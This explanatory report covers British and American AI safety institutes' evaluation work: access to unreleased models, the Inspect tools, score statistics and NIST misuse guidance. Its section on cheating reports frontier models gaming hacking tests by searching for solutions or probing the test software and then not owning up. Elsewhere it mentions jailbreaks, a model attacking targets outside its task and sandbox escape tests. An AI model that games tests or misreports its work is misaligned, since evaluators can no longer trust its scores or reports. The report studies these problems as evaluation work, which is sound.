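Dependence is a larger problem than critics of the companies usually assume, because UK AISI can keep good relations with a developer and still lose access through a decision in Washington. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this and calls any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, disagrees. He told a parliamentary committee that the institute still tests a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", and gave Astra as an example. One model withheld and one provided in the same month is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

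There is much less evidence that the institutes hold back findings for fear of offending anyone. UK AISI has reported safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In 2025 it reported that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. After losing access to Mythos 5.1, it still published simulations in which a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task.

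Developers also benefit from having their safeguards attacked by experts who can judge whether a recipe for a weapon would work, because they can fix the flaws before a criminal finds them. A company that ended the arrangement over one embarrassing report would lose that help.

An institute may still be cautious in ways outsiders can't see, such as by deciding not to study a question. CAISI's recent assessments of individual models on NIST's list concern Chinese open-weight models, while most of its evaluations of American models remain unpublished. This pattern is what we would expect if dependence on developers for access made CAISI cautious. But CAISI also has instructions to study foreign competition, and its agreements cover classified work, so it would probably publish a similar list even if it had no fear of losing access. A better test would compare what an institute finds in a developer's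 model with what it publishes, but only insiders can do that.

### Which questions can wait until after release

Losing early access most affects research that requires an unreleased model. Other research requires only a developer's cooperation, which can come before or after release.

| Question | What testers need | Can it wait until after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get past the safeguards of a product on sale? | Ordinary API access | Yes |
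| How well can an open-weight model carry out a cyber-attack? | The published weights | Yes |
| What could a closed model do if it did not refuse? | A version without safeguards | Yes, if the developer will provide one |
| When in training did a harmful behaviour appear? | Checkpoints and training data | Yes, if the developer will provide them |
| Which safeguards should the developer repair before launch? | An early version and time to attack it | No |
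| Which public systems need repair before attackers get the model? | A capable version before launch | No |

Delay matters even for questions that can wait until after release. A finding about a biological weapon may be just as accurate a month after launch, but much less useful. With access only after release, an institute could still do much of its scientific work, including comparing models over time and researching better ways to test them. The biggest loss would be the chance to prevent harm, which is the main reason for testing models before release.

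Mythos 5.1 is harder to assess because Anthropic has not released it to the general public. UK AISI can study Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on the same day and built on the same underlying model. But Mythos has looser safeguards for its approved users, so tests of Fable's refusals don't show what those users can do with Mythos.

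## Inspect and the other open-source evaluation tools

Inspect is UK AISI's free software for building and running evaluations. Unlike testing an unreleased model, writing such software doesn't require a developer's permission. JJ Allaire created Inspect, and the institute made it open-source in spring 2024, so anyone can read, use and change the code. UK AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded.

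Inspect is a tool for running tests, but someone still has to supply the questions, decide how the model may work on them and define a correct answer.

### One puzzle from prompt to score

The tutorial in UK AISI's documentation for Inspect includes a test made of capture-the-flag puzzles, each of which hides a piece of text, or flag, of the form `picoCTF{...}`. For example, a puzzle might be a text file containing `cvpbPGS{uryyb_jbeyq}`, which is the flag with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. Moving the letters another 13 places gives `picoCTF{hello_world}`. Inspect would run a dangerous puzzle in the same way as this harmless one.

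In Inspect, a task is a complete test that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input for the model and a target, which is usually the correct answer. In this puzzle, the input is the instruction to find the flag, and the target is `picoCTF{hello_world}`. The solver produces the answer. For a factual question it can be a single request to the model, but this puzzle needs an agent with two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python code. The scorer grades the answer.

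The run then goes as follows:

1. Inspect creates a sandbox for the puzzle and copies the text file into it. The sandbox is a Docker container, an isolated Linux environment.
2. Inspect tells the model that it is playing capture the flag, which tools it has, and that it should reason before it acts.
3. The model asks to display the file. Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, sends the command in and returns the output to the model.
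4. The model recognises the scrambled text and asks to run a few lines of Python that shift the letters back.
5. The model submits the flag, and the scorer checks whether the target appears in the submission. After a wrong answer the model can carry on working, up to a total of three submissions.
6. Inspect writes the score and the full exchange to a log.

Steps 3 and 4 are the agent loop, which can stall when a model writes that it will use a tool but doesn't call it. Inspect's built-in agent, described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, then sends a standard message telling the model to take the next step or submit an answer. The tutorial stops the puzzle after 30 messages so that a stuck agent cannot run forever.

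Each sample has its own sandbox, so nothing the agent does in one puzzle affects the next. By default, Inspect also cuts the sandbox off from the internet. But UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a user's own Docker settings replace all of Inspect's defaults, and Docker normally allows outgoing internet access, so the user must turn it off.

Scoring is simple here because the submission either contains the flag or doesn't. Prose answers usually need a model to grade them. In the tutorial's example of model grading, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader.

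An Inspect log records the task, the model, the settings, every sample and score, and how much text the model processed. If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original and can store the editor's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. An outsider with the log can therefore check how an institute reached a result and doesn't have to pay to run the test again.

### Why two users can get different scores

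Two people can run this puzzle on the same model with the same software and report different results, because Inspect's built-in agent allows one submission by default, while the tutorial allows three. If a model has a 40% chance of finding the flag on each try and the tries are independent, its expected success rate is 40% with one submission and 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, with three. Real tries are not independent, because a model that learns its first answer was wrong may change its approach or repeat the same mistake, but the expected success rate is still higher with three submissions than with one.

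Other settings matter too. The full version of the puzzle test, in UK AISI's *InterCode*, allows 50 messages by default, compared with 30 in the tutorial. It also adds software that players commonly use to solve the puzzles. UK AISI's *InterCode CTF* notes that its instructions to the model differ from those in the research paper that introduced the test.

The instructions in a prompt can noticeably change a model's score. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reported the Chinese open-weight model's mathematics scores from runs that used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai. The model had to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

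CAISI also had to set a budget for how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) an agent could use on each task. It counted output tokens at full weight, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. It allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified problem and a million for each CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzle. Another evaluator who gave the same agent a larger budget might get a higher score. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that raising such caps changes both measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

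Scores can differ because of chance as well as settings. In UK AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.82 on the Inspect version of a hacking test, compared with 0.73 in the original paper. The Inspect score comes from a single run with a margin of 0.12 either way, so chance could explain the whole gap.

To compare a model's Inspect score with anyone else's, a reader needs to know the test version, agent, prompt, tools, limits and grader, not just that the test was run in Inspect.

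### The tools that followed

Researchers using Inspect on its own have to write each test themselves. Many want to run published benchmarks, and without a shared library each team would have to adapt the same ones. *Announcing Inspect Evals* (Allaire, November 2024) introduced such a library, which UK AISI built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It has grown from dozens of tests to more than 200. CAISI used the library's version of FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of difficult science problems, to test GLM-5.2.

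The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit followed in August 2025. The sandboxes then available were too restrictive for realistic tests of agents. Some ran Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plugins that replace them:

- Docker Compose, for tests that need a few containers
- Kubernetes, for larger simulated environments that grow and shrink with demand
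- Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines and gives the strong isolation that high-risk tests need

The toolkit also includes a guide to choosing between sandboxes, based on which tools the agent can use, how hard it would be for the agent to break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. The letter-shifting puzzle needs little protection on any of these counts, while a test of whether an agent can escape needs a great deal. In 2025 UK AISI was mainly concerned about agents causing damage by accident, though it was already planning for models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes.

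UK AISI says another extension, Inspect Cyber, makes it easier to produce several variants of a hacking test and encourages test authors to verify that each can be solved. Without that check, a failed attempt could mean either that the test is broken or that the model isn't good enough to solve it.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a model's pass rate, the share of tasks it solves, can hide differences in behaviour. Of two models with similar pass rates, one may be more inclined to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. Software faults can also distort the pass rate. Evidence of these problems is in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did, but evaluators had too much to read once agents could work through long tests. UK AISI's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts.

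UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to search transcripts automatically, and the institute introduced it in early 2026. Users set up "scanners" that each look for one thing, such as refusals of tasks the model may have been able to do, attempts to use tools that were missing from the sandbox (a fault in the test), or signs that the model knew it was being tested. Many scanners rely on a language model, which can misread a transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* therefore tells users to read some transcripts themselves first and to check a sample of the scanner's results against human judgements.

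UK AISI released Transect in October 2026 for a later stage of the same work. It helps a person follow what an agent did, identify what needs closer investigation and check their interpretation against the transcript. The institute has also released the statistical tools HiBayES, for analysing scores, and optstop, for deciding when a test has run long enough.

Evaluation teams also need somewhere safe to run their tests, which Scout and Transect don't provide. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) says that nearly every serious evaluation team builds its supporting systems from scratch and that few document them. The Playbook describes these systems in five parts. "Evaluate" covers the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" explains how to track and control the cost of requests to model providers. "Run" covers the researcher's own machine,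 data and computing power, and "Scale" covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models. Some parts have public code, while others have only a description.

### Who uses the tools

UK AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code by June 2026. That shows wide interest, though some contributors may have fixed only one line. Add-ons that other people build for Inspect are better evidence, because they take more commitment. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 add-ons, of which UK AISI wrote five, Meridian Labs nine, and other people and organisations twelve. The last group includes Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

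Independent evaluators have adopted Inspect most fully. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and it now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. METR, another evaluator, runs its tests on Hawk, a cloud platform it built on Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

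CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says the centre also uses Inspect to run evaluations. It had too many transcripts to check by hand, so it built an automated reviewer on Inspect to look for agents that cheated. CAISI's agent tests of GLM-5.2, including the one on PortBench, used Inspect's built-in agent.

There is less evidence that frontier developers use the tools. Beaumont wrote in 2025 that companies use them and called them the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools, but he gave no figures and named no company. The Playbook's announcement names Apollo and METR but no frontier developer.

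### Why a government would write shared software

The simplest reason to share these tools is cost. Once UK AISI has paid for a secure sandbox, another team can copy it for almost nothing. A small institute in another country, or a university group, can then spend its money on research questions instead of infrastructure. Evaluators might reasonably hesitate to test a company's models with a framework that the company itself provides and controls.

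Shared software also makes results easier to compare. If two institutes use the same agent and log format, they can find the setting that made their results differ. Transluce's *Inspect*, a guide to that organisation's transcript-reading tool, describes how to import Inspect logs, so evaluators who prefer other analysis software can work from the same records.

The tools also give UK AISI influence that it lacks in law, because many users will keep free software's default settings. CAISI, an American agency, assessed a Chinese model using an agent that UK AISI had supplied, though no treaty or regulation required it to. This influence has limits. CAISI changed the agent for ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser attacks, to match the benchmark's official version more closely. And a developer that doesn't want to test for a danger, or to publish the result, can ignore Inspect.

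### Shared errors, upkeep and leaked answers

A mistake in a widely used test can affect the results of everyone who downloads it. In May 2026, maintainers fixed a fault in the Inspect version of 3CB, the hacking test on which GPT-4o scored 0.82. The code had passed the limit on a model's turns to the agent as a limit on submissions, so a puzzle meant to give the model ten turns would have let it make ten guesses. UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* records a similar mix-up in another set of hacking puzzles, from Google DeepMind. The same fault in a private framework would affect only one team's results, but open code gives many more people the chance to find it, and they can use the public change log to see which earlier results to doubt.

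Users can check their setup by first reproducing a known result. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, matching Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out errors in how it was running the model.

Maintenance can change scores even when it fixes a real problem. In April 2026, maintainers replaced an old agent in both sets of puzzles because it could get stuck when a provider's filter kept blocking the model. The new agent adds a sentence reminding the model to submit its answer, and the maintainers warned that this might make models submit earlier. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable. Maintenance is ongoing, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May, still carried a beta label two years after Inspect's launch.

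Meridian Labs' involvement makes the project less likely to fail when government staff leave. It also means that UK AISI depends on an organisation outside government for some of its basic tools.

When an institute publishes a test's questions and answers, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. Institutes can avoid this by publishing the software but keeping the questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Leaked answers could explain the difference, but so could the type of task, since a model may be better at repairing programs than at rewriting them in another language.

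## What an evaluation score measures

Suppose an institute uses Inspect to ask a model 100 chemistry questions ten times each, and the model gets 600 of the 1,000 answers right, for a score of 60%. A reader might take this score to measure how well the model does on these 100 questions, how well it would do on any questions of this kind, or how much it could help someone make a chemical weapon.

A claim about these 100 questions assumes only that the grader marked correctly and that the model worked out the answers instead of finding them somewhere. A claim about similar questions also assumes that the 100 are a fair sample. They aren't if the test writers picked questions that older models got wrong, or if the developer trained the model on the published answers. A claim about weapons assumes far more: that chemistry knowledge is what a would-be attacker lacks, that the model would still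 answer with its safeguards on, and that the attacker would have as much computing power as the testers used. Better statistics can help generalize from these questions to similar ones, but they can't show that a test resembles the danger.

### How uncertain is 60%?

The standard error of a score is roughly how far chance would typically move it from the true value. For n independent answers with a success rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If all 1,000 answers were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, would run from 57% to 63%.

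Answers to the same question are usually not independent. At the extreme, the model always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Repeating the questions then adds no information about how it would handle a new one, so the institute effectively has 100 answers. The standard error rises to 4.9 points, and the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

But if the institute only wants to know about these 100 questions, and the model always answers them the same way, the score has no uncertainty, because another run would give 60% again. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state which of the two quantities they are estimating. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". CAISI and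 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced the report, also known as NIST AI 800-3.

Most models fall between the extremes. Suppose this one has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, which still averages 60%. The variance of a single answer, 0.24, splits into 0.09 from differences between questions and 0.15 from inconsistency between answers to the same question. The standard error for generalized accuracy includes both parts and is √(0.09/100 + 0.15/1,000), or 3.2 points, while the one for benchmark accuracy includes only the second and is √(0.15/1,000), or 1.2 points.

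| How the model answers | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every question | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 90% chance on half, 30% on the rest | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Always right on 60, always wrong on 40 | 0 | 4.9 points |

In the middle case, repeating the same 100 questions could never reduce the standard error for similar questions below 3 points, while asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.5. An institute that wants to make a general claim should therefore usually pay for more questions before more repeats.

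Keller and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities with a generalized linear mixed model. This statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses the two to calculate the probability of a right answer, much as item response theory does. They applied it to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, their summary, gives estimates of generalized accuracy that are close to the ordinary averages but have narrower intervals.

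The method can also show what kind of uncertainty a test has. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one made of word problems about tables and the other of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models answered repeated questions more consistently than on the logical arguments, but their results varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic test, while adding questions would reduce it more on the table test. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a tester can't assume that a model that fails the questions rated easy will also fail those rated hard.

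The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. One risk is that results vary more than the statistical model allows. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple chance predicts, especially with agents. Their statistical model fitted two benchmarks much better once they allowed for this extra variation. An institute that ignores this variation may publish an interval that is too narrow, even after accounting for repeated questions.

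### Small samples and safety thresholds

UK AISI had already published its own approach in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which uses hierarchical models because evaluation results are nested. Answers belong to questions, questions to subjects, and subjects to broader domains. Suppose that five of the 100 chemistry questions are about toxins and the AI model gets all 50 of its answers to them right. Those answers alone give an estimated success rate of 100% on toxins, while the whole test gives 60%. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling to produce an estimate in between. This estimate stays closer to 60% if there are few toxin questions or if the AI model does about equally well in every other subject.

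The method is meant for cases with little data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Evaluations this small are common in tests of agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

HiBayES is also Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the results to get a probability for each possible success rate. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this would help with safety thresholds, which developers often write as single numbers. If a policy treats 25% on some test as dangerous, a model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%.

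In the chemistry example, where the score is 60%, suppose the threshold is 55%. The probability that the model is above the threshold is more than 99.9% if the standard error is 1.5 points, but about 85% if it is 4.9 points. (Both figures assume that the analyst had no strong view beforehand.) An official might reasonably order new safeguards in the first case and more testing in the second.

Evaluators can estimate generalized accuracy without Bayesian statistics by averaging each question's ten answers and treating the 100 averages as the data. This avoids the mistake of treating all 1,000 answers as independent. Luettgau and colleagues mostly compare their method with simple tests that handle nested data badly, which makes its advantage look larger. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a rival software package, evalstats, which mainly uses conventional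 statistics. Its authors concede that one of their own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods, and they think having no estimate of uncertainty is a much bigger problem than choosing the wrong statistical approach.

### Checking the grader

All these calculations assume that the grading is correct, which is less certain when another model does it. A grader that passes every right answer and one in five wrong ones would turn a true score of 50% into 60%. That 10-point error is twice the largest standard error in the table, and more repeats would not reduce it.

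As a remedy, UK AISI proposed in *LLM judges on trial* (2025) using Bayesian statistical models that estimate the evaluated model's performance and the grader's quality at the same time. In the chemistry example, people could mark 200 of the 1,000 answers alongside the automatic grader. The statistical model would then include a term for whether a person or the grader marked each answer. If the grader is more lenient than people on the same answers, the analyst can use that term to estimate by how much and correct the score. A further term could show whether the grader favours one developer's models.

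The correction is only as good as the human marks, so it works best where experts agree on what a right answer is. It still improves on common practice. Evalstats describes running statistics directly on raw grader scores as part of the status quo in AI evaluation and strongly warns against it.

### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

An evaluator who plans to collect 1,000 answers may need fewer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced optstop, a UK AISI tool that ends parts of an evaluation early. Optstop tracks a credible interval for each question and for the test as a whole. This interval is the range that has a stated probability (97% by default) of containing the true success rate. The tool has two rules for stopping.

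Under the precision rule, the test stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose. An evaluator who wants the chemistry score to within 5 points either way, an interval 10 points wide, could stop after about 450 answers if the answers were independent. If the model always answers each question the same way, even all 1,000 answers would leave the interval about 21 points wide. The stabilisation rule is needed in that case, because it stops the test when further answers barely narrow the interval.

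Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because a model that builds a working attack once in 200 tries may fail the first 50. optstop therefore delays stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, by treating the interval as five times wider than it is.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with three levels of performance, and planned about 2,000 answers for each. He collected every answer, then calculated where optstop would have stopped. It would have cut the number of answers by between 57% and 97%. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

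The savings may be smaller outside the nine settings tested. None of them involved an agent, although agents are the main reason evaluations have become so expensive. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the experiment never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately. In one simulation, intervals that were supposed to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He says explicitly that the tool guarantees a narrow interval but not an accurate one.

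When answers earned partial marks on a continuous scale, optstop would have ended testing after 54 to 142 of the 2,000 trials, before the model had been given all 200 questions. Stopping that early is fine for estimating generalized accuracy, but it is less suitable for a dangerous-capability test, where a single unasked question might have revealed the capability.

### How much computing to allow

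UK AISI wants to run fewer trials partly because each one now needs more computing. In March 2026, it reported on hacking tests it had run with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, in which both gave models much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones.

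McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, then tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on subjects other than hacking, using five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the testers told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct. In the other, they only confirmed that they had received it. Each attempt had a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. When a model's working record grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The team also included existing results from two hacking tests.

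Larger token budgets helped substantially on several benchmarks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

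The design limits what these results show about ability. Telling a model whether it was right is realistic for hacking, since attackers can see whether they got in, but not for an exam question. The team removed multiple-choice questions from the expert-knowledge test so that models could not try every option, but models could still use the feedback to rule out wrong answers. The mathematics test had only 12 problems, so its scores have a standard error of up to 14 percentage points as estimates of how models would do on similar problems.

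Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 80% success. On its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half.

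Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. One of the institute's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Newer models are the most likely to be able to complete such tasks, so a low limit hides more of their ability.

A high budget may make models look better simply through extra spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may be doing a task that would also take a person longer, or it may need more computing relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second reason makes its work less economical. UK AISI's evidence partly supports the first explanation, since the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with human working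 time.

A test meant to measure risk should give the model the budget an attacker could afford. With a limit of 50 million tokens, hacking attempts in the institute's tests cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal could easily pay that, so a test with a much lower limit would understate the danger. The cost is mainly a problem for the evaluator, who has to repeat many tasks for many models.

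Not every test needs a lot of computing. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is adequate where more computing barely changes it, but that a measure should account for the amount used where more computing raises the score a lot. Evaluators have to run a test with several amounts of computing at least once to find out which case applies. UK AISI now does this and is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones.

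### When models cheat

An agent with tools can sometimes get a correct answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Examples included searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer.

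The institute used a language model to review hacking runs and found attempts to cheat by every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimums, because the reviewer can miss cases. The rates for OpenAI's models are too close together to rank those models with confidence. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs and would have a standard error of 1.6 points even if all the runs were independent.

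When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating. UK AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish. The institute says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, though some may have gone unnoticed.

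CAISI searched its past transcripts and found cases in which a model had solved a task by using a solution it found online. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, NIST reports three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for the company's o3, and none for the other ten or so models. If each of GPT-5's three cases had been its only try at that puzzle, together they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score.

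Transcripts can also reveal problems that make a score too low, such as refusals and tool faults. UK AISI staff found both when they analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

Once an evaluator finds cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose that 50 of the 600 right answers in the chemistry test came from cheating:

- Counting them as successes leaves the score at 60%.
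- Counting them as failures gives 55%, which assumes that the model could not have answered honestly.
- Excluding them gives 550 out of 950, or 57.9%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest. That is probably too generous if models cheat more when they are stuck.
- Closing the loophole and running those questions again gives a direct answer, but it costs more and the model may find another loophole.

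If the evaluator has found all the cheating, the score the model would have got without cheating must lie between 55% and 60%, so publishing both figures is better than publishing only one without explanation. The range will be wider where cheating is common. UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score used to support a claim about risk should come with a separate count of the methods the model used to get it. A model that breaks into the testing software to steal a flag has failed the puzzle, but it has also shown that it can break into software and will do so without permission. Marking the run only as a failure would leave out the more worrying result.

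## Guidance for developers and NIST's measurement tradition

An institute that learns how test scores go wrong can correct its own tests, but developers and private evaluators run tests too. NIST, the agency that houses the American centre, publishes voluntary guidance to help improve those tests. Because it can't require anyone to follow the guidance, it asks potential users to help write it.

### How NIST works

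NIST specialises in giving industries common ways to measure things. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data hidden from their developers. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Every model gets the same questions and is scored the same way.

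NIST's guidance usually starts as an "initial public draft" with a deadline for comments. Staff then revise it, sometimes into another draft. Anyone can comment, but NIST warns that the public may be able to obtain comments under freedom of information law. NIST sometimes asks questions before drafting. A presentation by NIST (2026) reports about 400 responses to its questions on the security of AI agents.

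This work produces measurements, guidelines and standards, which differ in how many people have to agree on them. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 scored lower in mathematics without its developer's prompt is a measurement. A guideline is one organisation's advice to others. In January 2025, for example, NIST advised developers to record their prompts and other test settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A voluntary standard is a text that the members of a standards body have agreed on.

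NIST cannot write an international standard alone, so it prepares "zero drafts" for standards bodies to work from. One will cover AI testing, and NIST intends it to fit with the standards of ISO and IEC, two international bodies. Another will cover model and dataset documentation.

### AI 800-1: managing the risk of misuse

AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is NIST's most detailed advice to developers about misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. Both cover large general-purpose models that could help with weapons, cyber-attacks or sexual images of children.

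The guidance has seven objectives. In the 2025 version, a developer planning a model that might be good at finding flaws in software would do the following:

1. Identify the risk. Before training, the developer studies similar models already in use and writes "threat profiles" of who might misuse the new one and how. A criminal gang and a foreign state need separate profiles, because they would use the same ability differently.
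2. Plan. The developer decides which safeguards each expected ability would require, and what to do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. Protect the model. If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the developer guards the weights against hackers and its own staff.
4. Measure. The developer starts with cheap automated tests and moves to costly, realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get past the safeguards.
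5. Mitigate. The developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
6. Monitor. After release, the developer watches for misuse and promises not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith.
7. Disclose. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards and decisions.

NIST also lists documents that would show whether a developer had done each step. For a red-team exercise, these include descriptions of the team's goal, expertise, access and time. An outsider could use that information to tell a serious exercise from a token one.

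The 2025 draft applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do. If a gang could break into ten companies a year with existing tools and the model would let it break into twelve, the marginal risk is the extra two. Estimates like this are hard to make. NIST acknowledges that testers may lack an attacker's time and expertise, that test results may not carry over to the real world, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than the model.

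### What the comments changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that NIST had treated very different models alike. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the same association, wanted NIST to give more attention to companies that come between the developer and the user. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned against expecting developers to apply safety protocols that did not yet exist. SIIA and AI Alliance both asked NIST to adopt the idea of marginal risk, which another Commerce Department agency had recommended in a report on open-weight models published four days after the draft. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, also compared the draft with that report.

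| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to abilities, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Marginal risk | Compare the model's help with other tools, without using the term | Named as the scope of the whole document |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Choose people able to succeed, with independence as one factor |
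| Risk too high to release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Other parties | Encouraged to share information | Specific advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Testing methods | Advice within the objectives | Also a long appendix comparing types of test |

The AI Alliance claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The changes are consistent with that claim, but several groups had asked for the same things, so it is hard to credit any one of them. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, but NIST kept the seven objectives and added a diagram showing when each applies. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra detail on timing.

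In the 2025 draft, NIST no longer asks developers to set risk thresholds. This is the most important change, though NIST left it out of its list of key updates. If a developer sets a threshold before training, outsiders can compare its later decision with that threshold. NIST still asks developers to record why they judged a release acceptable, but they could write that explanation after seeing the test results.

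### Open-weight models

Much of AI 800-1 assumes that the developer controls access to the model. A company can block a user or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can do neither after publishing the weights. In 2024 NIST warned that publishing weights could severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse, and suggested looking for other ways to detect it.

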